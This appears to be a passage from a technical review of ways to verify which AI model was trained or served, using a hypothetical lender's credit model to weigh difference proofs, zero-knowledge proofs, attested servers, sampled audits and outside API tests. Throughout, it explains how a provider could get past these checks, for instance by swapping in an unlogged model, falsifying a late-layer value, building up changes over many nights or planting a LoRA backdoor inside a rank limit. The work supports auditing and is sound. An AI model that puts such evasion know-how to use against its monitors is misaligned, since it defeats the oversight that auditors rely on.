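Shang and colleagues timed their prototype on artificial blocks of several sizes. For a block of 4096 by 4096 they report:

| Policy | Size of proof | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, with 40 sums | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 s |
| Rank 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 s |
| 100 changed entries | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 s |

A block with four times as many weights takes about four times as long to prove, but the proof's length and checking time stay practically the same. At 19 seconds per block, size proofs for a model with 7 billion weights would take a little over two hours, or less with several processors.

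The only real model in the revised version is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Its combined proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full set of changes. The policy limited changes to the feedforward matrices to a size of 3.0, and the layers without LoRA had changed by between 0.3 and 2.9. That is odd, because LoRA normally leaves such layers unchanged. An auditor could confirm that a layer hadn't changed just by comparing two hashes.

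These measurements come from a Python prototype that leaves out some of the cryptography. It simulates the polynomial commitments and uses ordinary hashes in its range proofs, which show that a hidden number lies within bounds. The range-proof design it follows needs commitments that can be added together without being opened, and hashes can't be combined this way. The timings therefore show how running time grows with block size, but a secure implementation would be slower. Checking would probably slow down the most, because real polynomial commitments would need the same kind of operation as a standard general-purpose proof, which took 3.2 milliseconds to check in the same paper.

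The first version reported a 3.8 MB proof for a much larger model, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The proof reportedly took 8.2 minutes to produce on one graphics processor and 310 milliseconds to check. According to the appendix, the released files contain artificial weights with the same dimensions because licences restrict the real ones. The revised version doesn't repeat these figures.

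The lender would also have to arrange a trusted setup, in which someone uses a secret to calculate the public values that the polynomial commitments depend on, then deletes the secret. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs, so the lender can't run the setup itself. Shang and colleagues mention alternatives that need no trusted setup but produce larger proofs.

### Do short proofs need a structured change?

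Shang and colleagues also argue that no proof of a model's change can be short without restrictions such as low rank. By their theorem, if a policy lets up to a fixed share of the n weights change in any way, a proof must grow in proportion to n.

This seems to conflict with a well-known result in cryptography, that general-purpose succinct proofs are short for any statement a computer can check efficiently, whether or not the data have special structure. In the paper's example, Groth16, a widely used proof system, produced a 192-byte proof that a block's change was within a size limit, both for 1024 by 1024 weights and for 4096 by 4096. That is about 350 times shorter than the specialised size proof. The paper's first version had put a general-purpose proof for a whole model at more than 1 GB.

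The two results are compatible because they assume different opponents. The theorem covers only proofs that resist a provider with unlimited computing power, and it leaves out commitments. Groth16 and the three difference proofs resist only providers that cannot break the underlying cryptography. With unlimited computing power, a lender could find a second model that matched its commitment in a difference proof. The theorem therefore does not apply to any of the schemes an auditor would use.

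The argument for the theorem also has two gaps. In it, Alice holds the base model and Bob the changed one. If a short proof existed, Alice could send it to Bob, and he could tell whether the models differ in at most t weights or in at least 3t. The first gap is that the argument assumes this task requires a message proportional to n, but a short message is enough if t is a fixed share of the weights. Suppose t is 10%. Alice sends 100 randomly chosen weights with their positions, and Bob counts how many differ from his own. He expects about 10 if the models are within the limit and about 30 if they are far outside it. If he sets the cutoff at 20, he will be wrong less than 1% of the time, however large the model is. The linear bound is known only when the two counts Bob must tell apart are much closer together, so a repaired argument would have to use such cases. The second gap is that Alice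 has only the base model, while the software that makes the proof needs both.

Structure does save the provider work. The general-purpose proof for a 4096 by 4096 block took about 11 hours to produce, and the specialised one took 19 seconds. But the general-purpose proof, which uses Groth16, checks the exact size, so it has none of the slack in the table above. The version timed here covers only the sum of squares, and linking it to the logged commitments would add work. For the lender's four weights, even the full general-purpose proof would be easy to produce and would be the better choice. For a large language model, a provider would need the faster specialised method with a corrected size test.

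### Proofs of the training itself

A difference proof shows that the model's weights changed by no more than a set limit, but it doesn't show that training on repayment data caused the change. The lender could have set the new weights by hand. To rule that out, it would have to prove that the training computation produced them.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for LoRA. It proves that a released model came from a public starting model through a declared training procedure, using data the provider had committed to. The commitment covers the data's sources, licences and preparation, and includes counters for quotas. A lender, for example, could prove that no more than a tenth of its training records came from one region. The provider can keep secret which records went into each batch.

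The software produces a proof for each training step, then combines these into one proof for the whole run. Each step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove, for LoRA ranks of 8 and 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would therefore take between two and four days, on top of the training time. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB, and an auditor can check it in under 200 milliseconds.

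The provider has to change how it trains because proof systems of this kind work with whole numbers. The software uses fixed-point arithmetic and looks up some functions in tables. Akgül and colleagues report that this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%. The proof covers only the model trained in this way, not one that the lender trained from the same data with its usual software.

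VeriLoRA, a 2026 system by Liao and colleagues, also proves LoRA fine-tuning and works on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof of each step covers the model's calculation on one batch, the backward pass that finds the gradients and the update of the weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that one step on the largest model, OPT-13B, took about 250 seconds to prove on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 200 steps would take about 14 hours and 10,000 steps about 29 days. For training that adjusts all the weights, the largest demonstration the paper cites is zkDL, which handled image-recognition networks with tens of millions of parameters.

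These proofs are slower than replay, but they cover every step the provider proves rather than just a sample, and the auditor doesn't need to see the model. A lender that changed one of 200 steps couldn't complete the proof. An auditor who checked ten steps under ReplayAudit would usually miss the change.

### A design for the largest training runs

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the largest models' pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. They cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, but they estimate an increase of only 2 to 10%.

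Most of the saving comes from proving only small, randomly chosen parts of the run. The design works in three stages:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a private description of the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, its software hashes six intermediate results in each layer at every step. Devices that the auditor controls record the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
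3. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its results. The developer reruns that part on its own graphics processors and proves that the chosen entries follow from the hashed inputs.

In contrast with earlier systems, the proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that graphics processors really perform. Each multiplication and addition would need about 90 elementary conditions in the proof. Checking every one in a training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, would be about 82,000 times as much work as the sampling that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. For a typical challenge, they estimate:

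| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 graphics processors | Cost | Number in a run of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 min | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 |

The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Proving all 100,000 steps in full would cost about $1.4 billion.

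Like replay audits, sampling can miss small amounts of falsification. For each matrix the developer has to prove, the auditor would check 4,605 entries. If 1% of the entries were false, she would miss them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If 0.1% were false, she would miss them 1% of the time, and if 0.01% were false, 63% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no firm guarantee for deviations below 1%.

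The design is better suited to limits on the whole run. A developer could commit in advance to a maximum amount of computation, and each proof would check a running total against it. Large amounts of secret extra training data would also be easy to find. If a developer trained on twice the declared data, seven randomly chosen checks of the input would detect it with 99% probability. Detecting 10% more data with the same probability would take 49 checks. By the same formula, detecting 1% more would take 463, and an extra 1% could be enough for the lender to change how its model treats one group of applicants.

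Only part of this has been measured. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight graphics processors and found that making the computation repeatable slowed it by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with 8,192. Xia and colleagues had measured a slowdown of 49.9% at 2,048 tokens. One likely reason for the difference is that Peigné-Lefebvre's team chose a deterministic version of each operation individually instead of using their software's general deterministic setting. Their figures don't cover tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several processors and is common in large runs. Repeatable methods of combining those processors' results reduced communication speed by 64 to 89%.

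The proof times and costs are estimates. They assume that each graphics processor can handle a million conditions per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full backward pass in the arithmetic that graphics processors use. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they write that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They list 13 open problems and expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

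The proposal would be of little use to the lender even if it worked, because a credit model trained on one machine produces no traffic between machines for the auditor to record. The model is also small enough for the general-purpose methods to handle.

### Small changes with large effects

A provider that stays within a policy can still do harm. Shang and colleagues write that their method "constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves", and they recommend combining it with tests of behaviour.

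In the lender's model, two of the three policies barely limit behaviour. The model's weights form a single row of four, so any change to them has a rank of at most 1 and satisfies a rank-1 policy. A policy that allows only one weight to change doesn't limit how far that weight moves, so it would permit the 0.06 drop in the debt weight that caused the applicant to lose her loan in the replay example.

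A size limit can guarantee something about behaviour if it is tight enough. In this simple model, an applicant's score can't change by more than the size of the update multiplied by the size of her figures. For the applicant with figures of 1, 2, 1 and 1, the size of her figures is √7, or about 2.65. She was 0.05 above the approval threshold in January, so no update smaller than about 0.019 could have turned her approval into a refusal. The lender's update was larger, at 0.063, and it did turn her approval into a refusal.

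Shang and colleagues point out that a similar bound exists for larger networks but can be very loose. Each layer may magnify a change made in the layers before it. If each of 30 layers could double the change, the worst-case effect would be a billion times as large as the original change. Real changes rarely have effects near that size, but a policy strict enough to rule out the worst case would forbid all useful training.

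Providers will therefore need looser limits. The first version suggested a size limit of two to three times that of a normal update. With the limit set at three times, the published size test would still pass an update six times the normal size about a third of the time. As with the drift measures, each proof also has to compare the new model with the January model. If each night's proof compared the new model only with the previous night's, a lender making rank-4 changes to a 4096 by 4096 block could build up a full-rank change, and so make any change at all to the block, in 1,024 nights.

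The first version argued for such policies on the grounds that inserting a backdoor or removing safety training usually takes large or coordinated changes, so a limit makes an attacker's work harder. But the same paper cites research on backdoors inserted through LoRA and similar methods. An attacker who planted one with rank-8 LoRA would satisfy a rank-8 policy without having to hide anything.

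## Can a record show which model gave a particular answer?

Hash chains, replay and difference proofs all concern stored models, not the server that answers users. If the lender's unlogged trial model refused the applicant in June, even a flawless history of the main model won't show that. The auditor also needs evidence linking the refusal to a particular version.

### Signing each answer

Nagaraj proposes that the provider sign every answer together with the model's hash and the time:

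Sigₜ(y) = Sign(y, hₜ, t)

Here y is the answer and hₜ is the hash-chain value of the model in use at time t. If the applicant receives this signature with her refusal, the lender can't later attribute the refusal to a different version. If the lender signed only after she complained, it could name whichever version suited it.

The formula leaves out the applicant's figures, so a signed refusal would fit anyone the lender refused at that moment, and the lender could attach it to the wrong application. Adding a salted hash of the figures would prevent this. The lender should also sign the score, because many models might refuse the applicant but few would give her a score of exactly 0.10.

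A signature is only as reliable as the control over its key. If the lender's staff hold the key, they can let the trial model refuse the applicant and then sign a record that pairs the refusal with the main model's hash. The auditor may be able to expose this by loading the weights that match the hash, entering the applicant's figures and comparing the scores. If the lender named the January version, she gets 0.20, an approval, which contradicts the signed refusal. But the check won't reveal the switch if the two models give the same score, and she can't run it unless someone kept the weights.

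Anyone who stole the key could forge answers in the lender's name, and the lender could disown genuine answers by blaming the thief. Nagaraj therefore proposes keeping the key inside a trusted execution environment, where staff and intruders cannot reach it.

### Attesting the server

Trusted execution environments now extend to the graphics processors that run large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which Intel's TDX isolates a virtual machine from the server's operator and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode extends that isolation to the graphics processor. The auditor receives one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the graphics processor.

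The virtual machine's attestation covers the software loaded at launch, but the weights may arrive later from a separate disk, as they did in Asad and Grunseid's tests. In that case, the auditor can tell which model the software used only if the measured software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to a signed statement.

Nagaraj would run training inside the environment too. At every update it would sign the hashes of the old weights, the change and the batch of data. With answers signed under the same protection, an auditor could follow an unbroken line from the validated model to the refusal. The trial model could not have refused the applicant unnoticed, because outside the environment it couldn't produce a valid signature, and inside it the environment would have measured and reported it. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

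- The hardware is sound, so that nobody can extract the key or falsify a measurement.
- Every answer carries a signature, and the recipient rejects any answer without one.
- Nothing alters an answer after the environment has signed it.

In 2025, several research teams published attacks that broke such protections using physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. This is a serious limitation in the lender's case, because the suspected party may own the building that houses the server.

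Apple's devices automatically reject unverified servers, but a loan applicant who gets a refusal letter has no device to check it for her. If the lender leaves out the signature, she will probably just accept the letter.

Nagaraj thinks the gap most likely to arise in practice is that a result can be changed after it is signed. For example, the environment might sign the applicant's score of 0.20, and a program outside it might then apply the raised threshold of 0.25 and refuse her, even though every signature would be valid. The lender can close this gap by applying the threshold inside the environment and signing the final decision.

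### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Their results for NVIDIA's B200 graphics processors were:

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one processor, tuned software | Under 1% |
| A model with 229 billion weights on four processors | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight processors | About 3% |
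| Answering requests on one processor, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight processors | 10–13% |

The differences come from communication, since the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Each command to the graphics processor passes through an encrypted channel, which raises the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In one test, a program that sent about 181 commands for each step of generating text took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the program bundled those commands into one, it took 1.04 times as long. Traffic between graphics processors is also encrypted, which accounts for the slowdown in training.

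*EnclaveX* (2026) found the same kind of bottleneck on NVIDIA's H200. The slowdown was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as both grew. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

### Auditing a random sample of answers

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, object that protected graphics processors tie a provider to particular NVIDIA hardware. Their own system leaves the serving hardware alone and checks a small sample of answers:

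1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model, which serves as the reference.
2. Each time the model chooses a token, the provider's software records the scores behind the choice. It sends the user a commitment to these scores along with the answer. The records take about 1 KB per token.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. Once she has an answer, she reveals who she is and asks for a proof.
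4. The provider reruns the request on the reference model and proves how far the recorded scores are from the reference scores.

The rerun has to feed the reference model the tokens of the original answer. Otherwise, a tiny rounding difference could lead the model to choose a different token early on, and the rest of the two texts would not be comparable.

Guo and colleagues measure the difference at each token by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the served model gives two possible words 60% and 40%, and the reference gives each 50%, the distance is 0.1. Honest rounding rarely produces distances this large, so the auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. For Llama 3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, the results were:

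| Version that answered | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Chance of flagging a request |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 16-bit version | 0.017% | Under 0.001% (estimated) |
| Cheaper 8-bit version | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model | 11% | 42–99% |

Across all four models in the study, the chance of flagging an 8-bit answer ranged from 1.3% to 10.3%. These low rates can be enough because the auditor can repeat the test. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests and an audit detects a false answer with probability d, the number of audits needed to catch it with 95% probability is

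N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − αd)

If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and d is 1%, this gives about 3,000 audits. If the provider substitutes Llama 3 8B, 29 to 70 audits are enough.

A single flag could be a false alarm, so Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three flags in 3,000 audits a day. With d at 1%, a cheating provider would exceed that limit on about 35% of days, and would almost certainly exceed it at least once in a month. They observed no false alarms but tested only a few thousand requests. Their estimate of a false-alarm rate below 0.001% comes from a statistical model fitted to the most extreme results from honest runs.

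Recording the scores reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. At that rate, 3,000 audits take as much time as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary requests, which is 0.12% to 0.27% of the work of a service that handles a billion requests a day. The number of audits doesn't shrink with the size of the service, so a provider with 100,000 requests a day would spend at least 12 times as long on audits as on its customers' requests.

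The prototype also ran the audited computation inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, as AFTUNE does when it rechecks parts of an answer. The auditor therefore still has to trust that processor, but not the graphics processors that serve the public. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted execution environment but would require more computation.

The system is suited to catching a provider that cheats on many requests to save money. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats at least 10% of the time, and they exclude one that would pay extra to serve a different model. Their experiments covered smaller models and lower precision, but not a retrained model of the same size, which is what the lender's auditor suspects.

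### Checking one path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the cost of checking an answer by examining only a small part of the computation behind it. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which calculates one number from the numbers in the layer before. The server puts all these numbers in a Merkle tree and sends the client the root. The client then picks an output unit at random, and the server discloses its value, the values that feed into it and the weights between them. The client checks that

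aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where aⱼ is the value of the chosen unit, aᵢ are the values feeding into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The weights must match a commitment that the provider published in advance. The client next picks one of the feeding units at random and checks it the same way, and she continues until she reaches the input, which she already knows. In a network with 30 layers of 1,000 units, this path covers 30 of the 30,000 units.

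A conventional cryptographic proof needs computationally intensive operations for every elementary step of the computation, so it typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computing as the computation it proves. With the sampled path, the server has already calculated all the numbers to produce its answer, so it only has to hash them and look up the ones the client requests. This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, although the proofs are somewhat larger and reveal some of the weights.

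Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B. It always caught a server that ran a model with very different behaviour, and several attempts to forge a convincing set of numbers for a different model failed. They had also tried checking single units at random, but a check in an early layer would usually pass because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers.

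A server that runs the right model and then falsifies its result is much harder to catch. Suppose it changes one value in the next-to-last layer just enough to alter the answer. The output unit will pass its check because its value follows correctly from the false one. If that layer has 1,000 units, the path passes through the altered unit only once in 1,000 attempts. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their test is very unlikely to detect such tampering in language models, and they leave the problem open. They write that their analysis extends to any kind of cheating for models with only two possible answers. It is hard to see why, since the same forgery could turn one of the lender's approvals into a refusal.

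The method therefore relies on repetition or on penalties. At a detection rate of one in 1,000, cheating loses money on average only if the penalty is more than 999 times the gain. Checking 100 paths instead of one would raise an auditor's chance of catching the forgery to only about 10%. These odds might deter a company that cheats on millions of answers to save computing costs, but they would be little help to an applicant who wants to know about one refusal.

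### Proving every step of an answer

A full zero-knowledge proof gives near certainty about which model produced a single answer, without revealing the model's weights. The latest performance measurements come from FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company Anthropic and several academic and industrial partners released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

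Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that also proves every step but doesn't hide the weights. The figures for Sable are for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion weights for each token:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Tokens proved per second on one graphics processor | About 110 | About 44 |
| Time compared with ordinary serving | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
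| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof on one processor core or thread | 21 s | 19 s |

The comparisons with ordinary serving use different baselines. Help Net Security compares FlashProve's cost with that of a widely used serving program running an 8-bit version of the model, while Solberg compares Sable with his own software running the version of the model that Sable proves. He puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents.

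Both figures are a large improvement on an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. But FlashProve is still limited to 1,024 tokens of text, works only with models that use part of their weights for each token, and can't prove answers that involve random choices of words. Sable proves texts of up to 16,384 tokens and can cover random choices if the client helps to fix the random numbers.

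Before using FlashProve, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider must make a new one to keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design without this limit. Sable's proofs would gradually reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg estimates that this would take about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

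A provider would also have to change the model it serves, because both systems prove a version that calculates in whole numbers and gives different answers from the usual one. Solberg found that Sable's most likely next token matched the usual model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the most likely tokens of their whole-number model, and none matched throughout. The provider could not have proved any of these replies under the strict rule, which accepts only the most likely token, even though the right model had written them. FlashProve's looser rule accepts other likely tokens but gives the client a weaker guarantee.

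The proof shows that the committed model gives this answer to this input, but not that the provider ran that model at the time. For a long text the difference hardly matters, because another model would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same words. It matters more for a loan decision, which has only two possible outcomes. If the trial model refused the applicant and the main model would have refused her too, the lender could truthfully prove that the main model refuses her, even though the trial model made the decision. Including the exact score in the statement being proved would make such a coincidence less likely.

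### Receipts for the steps inside an answer

Sometimes an auditor wants to know how a model reached its answer as well as which model it was. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, tested whether records can distinguish two computations that end in the same result. He trained small models to take four numbers a, b, c and d and calculate

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

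answer = z₃ mod 8

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. For the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 1, z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. Belay then ran the model again and replaced the 4 with 12. This changed z₃ to 13, but the answer was still 5. An observer who saw only the answers could not have told the two runs apart.

Software attached to the model recorded z₂ and z₃ as the model used them and produced two kinds of receipt. An exact receipt identifies one event in one run. An abstract receipt records only the value, such as z₂ = 4, so every run with that value produces the same receipt. The software authenticated the records with an HMAC, a short tag calculated from the record and a secret key. A verifier with the same key can detect altered, missing or reordered receipts. But the verifier could also use that key to forge receipts, so they would not convince a court that distrusts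 both sides. Digital signatures would solve this problem.

Belay also used the verified value of z₂ to make certain words slightly more likely in short reports about the calculation. The meaning stayed the same, but a detector could recover the value from the choice of words. He tested a simple network with 12,648 weights and a 546,088-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Both correctly distinguished all 128 pairs of runs in a public test and all 128 in a sealed one. Belay acknowledges that a separate authenticated record would be simpler and stronger wherever someone can store it.

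These models could reach an answer only through z₂ and z₃. Belay also trained three transformers on the answers alone, and all three learned the task perfectly. When he searched one of them for z₂ at 20 places, his best method identified the value only 23.8% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The value may still have been there in a form his method could not read. So for an ordinary language model, someone would first have to find internal values worth recording.

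Belay assumes that nobody has tampered with the recording software or obtained its key, so the receipts would prove little if a dishonest lender ran the software itself. An auditor who can rerun the exact computation doesn't need receipts. With the lender's weights and the applicant's figures, she can calculate that debt took 0.72 off the score.

### Testing a service from outside

An auditor who gets no help from the provider can still send requests to the service and compare its answers with those of a genuine copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rank each answer from the service among answers that a local copy gives to the same request. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. They tested the method against lower precision, harmful retraining, hidden instructions and complete substitution of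 the model. The test requests look ordinary, so a provider can't easily recognise them and switch to the genuine model.

An honest provider can serve the same model in many ways, and a good test must not mistake these for substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a local copy of the model to find answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to give. False alarms stayed within the set limit on all 26 honest services tested. When a provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the method detected it after a few hundred requests. This cost a few cents and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

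Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each word. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that these probabilities are stronger evidence than the text alone, but that many services don't offer them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to monitor services for changes.

Outside tests are easy to run, but they only provide evidence about the service as a whole during the test period. Suppose the auditor has a copy of the lender's main model and sends in test applications during the week in June when the trial model handled a tenth of the traffic. If the two models disagree about one applicant in 20, only about one test in 200 will reveal a difference, and she needs about 600 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. By July the trial model is gone, and tests can no longer detect it. Even if a test in June revealed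 a difference, it would show only that a second model was in use, not that it refused this applicant.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Cost | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed answers | Whoever controls the key | One signature per answer | Which version the provider named when it answered |
| Attested server | The hardware and its maker, and that nothing alters signed answers | About 1–3% on well-tuned B200 systems | Which software and weights produced a signed answer, if the software hashes the weights |
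| IMMACULATE | A trusted environment on an ordinary processor, and that the provider can't recognise her requests | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400–900 times the usual time for each audited request | Whether a cheaper model gives a sizeable share of the answers |
| Sampled paths | That penalties or repeated checks deter the provider | Milliseconds per answer | Whether a very different model gave the answer |
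| FlashProve | The cryptography and the checking software | 72–94 times ordinary serving | That the committed whole-number model gives this answer |
| Sable | The cryptography and the checking software | 41–50 times ordinary serving, and it gradually reveals the weights | That the committed whole-number model gives this answer, including random word choices |
| Receipts for internal values | The recording software and its secret key | Unknown for large models | Which recorded values the model used on the way to an answer |
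| Outside tests | That her copy is genuine and the service doesn't treat tests differently | A few hundred requests, costing cents | Whether the service as a whole differs from the copy |

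## What can a genuine record still fail to reveal?

Suppose the lender's records are genuine. The hashes match, replays confirm the updates, and an attested server shows which weights produced the applicant's refusal in June. The auditor may still not know what decisions those weights would produce for other applicants, or whether training is pushing the model steadily in one direction. She has to test and measure to find out, and both methods have limits that better cryptography can't remove.

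### The smallest change a test can detect

Nagaraj proves that any test of a model's outputs will miss some changes to its weights. In the test he analyses, the auditor measures the output divergence between the January and June versions on a fixed set of inputs. Hardware causes small differences of its own, so she ignores any divergence up to a threshold δ. The proof has three steps:

1. The model calculates its output probabilities with continuous functions, so a small enough change in the weights changes the probabilities as little as one likes.
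2. The divergence varies continuously with the probabilities, and it is zero if the weights stay the same.
3. For any δ above zero, there is therefore a distance r such that every weight change smaller than r gives a divergence below δ.

The argument holds for a model of any size and for changes in any direction. It doesn't give the size of r or the rate at which r shrinks as the test improves, and Nagaraj doesn't claim that it does. An auditor who wants a figure has to calculate it for their own test. With δ at 0.001, a test on one applicant would miss a fall in the applicant's estimated chance of repaying from 60% to 58%, but would detect a fall to 57%.

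Nagaraj illustrated the floor on his 24-weight classifier, using 20 random directions chosen to have little effect on the model's error. All 20 changes stayed below a threshold of 0.001 when he moved the weights by 0.01, but none did when he moved them by 0.05. In a separate study he calibrated the threshold against simulated hardware noise and got 0.000001, which even the smaller changes would have exceeded many times over. The floor therefore depends heavily on how noisy the measurement is.

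He concludes that no monitoring by telemetry alone can detect arbitrarily small drift. That is too broad if the hashes are genuine, because comparing two hashes reveals any change to a model that is meant to stay fixed. But the lender's model is meant to change every night, so its hash will always be different, and the auditor needs to know whether the change matters.

### Why the floor cannot set an audit schedule

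Nagaraj defines the floor as the size of the largest weight change that the test would miss:

ε*(δ) = sup { ‖ΔW‖ : D_test(ΔW) ≤ δ }

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the size of the change, D_test is the divergence on the test inputs, and "sup" is in effect the maximum. He uses ε* to decide how often someone should inspect the weights directly, but in his own model ε* is infinite.

The model is a softmax classifier, which scores each class and turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Suppose the lender used one with two classes, "repays" and "defaults", with income weights of 0.8 and 0.3. Adding 1,000 to both weights would leave their difference at 0.5 and every probability unchanged. The same is true of adding any other number, so there is no limit to the size of an undetectable change.

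The recommended inspection frequency is μ/ε*, where μ is the assumed speed of undetected drift. With ε* infinite, the frequency is zero, so nobody would ever inspect the model. Nagaraj recognises that these equal shifts don't affect behaviour, but he discusses them only for a test with perfect resolution (δ = 0), and they pass the test at every other δ too.

Leaving out the equal shifts would make ε* finite in his small classifier, because a change in any other direction affects its results on the 80 test inputs. That won't be true of every model and test set. If every applicant in the test set for the lender's four-weight model had a savings figure of zero, changing the savings weight from 0.10 to −0.90 would not change any test result. But the applicant with figures of 1, 2, 1 and 1, who scored 0.20 in January, would now score −0.80.

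The equal shift of 1,000 is harmless, while the much smaller change to the savings weight would ruin many applications, and the test gives a divergence of zero for both. The auditor therefore needs a limit on the change in behaviour outside the test set:

B(δ) = sup { D_all(ΔW) : D_test(ΔW) ≤ δ }

D_all is the divergence over all the applicants the model might score. The theorem puts no limit on B, because the proof deals only with the test inputs. Nagaraj's guarantee that the test will detect drift assumes that the test set represents the whole range of inputs, which an auditor would need to establish.

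She can make a weaker claim without that assumption by drawing her tests at random from real applications. If both versions agree on all 299 randomly drawn applications, she can be 95% confident that they would differ on fewer than 1% of all such applications, though the refused applicant's could be among those.

The auditor has to keep the tests secret from the lender unless she already holds a commitment to the June weights, in which case she can draw the tests afterwards. Nagaraj would also replace a secret set periodically. The auditor needs the January model's answers to every new set for comparison, so someone has to keep the January weights.

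### A low false-alarm rate does not mean few misses

Nagaraj sets his test's threshold so that false alarms, in which an unchanged model fails, occur with a chosen probability α, such as 5%. In Proposition 11.4, he states that if a provider declares one model and serves another that differs by enough, the test will pass the provider with a probability of at most α, plus a negligible allowance for breaking the hash function. This treats the false-alarm rate as a limit on the miss rate, which is the probability that a changed model passes.

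The two rates are separate. Suppose a test's results vary around an average of 0 for an unchanged model, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a changed model the average is higher, and the chance of a miss is:

| Average result for the changed model | Misses with α = 5% | Misses with α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 5% |

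Allowing fewer false alarms makes misses more common, not rarer as the proposition implies. For example, a test that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses everything.

The proof wrongly applies a result about what happens as a change grows without limit to any change above a certain size. Defining "enough" as a difference so large that the test misses it at most α of the time would make the proposition true, but only by definition, so the auditor would learn nothing from it.

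Nagaraj's simulation doesn't measure the miss rate either. The test detected all five changed models he tried, but even the smallest change produced a divergence about 28 times the threshold. Misses are most likely when the divergence is close to the threshold, and he didn't test any changes that small.

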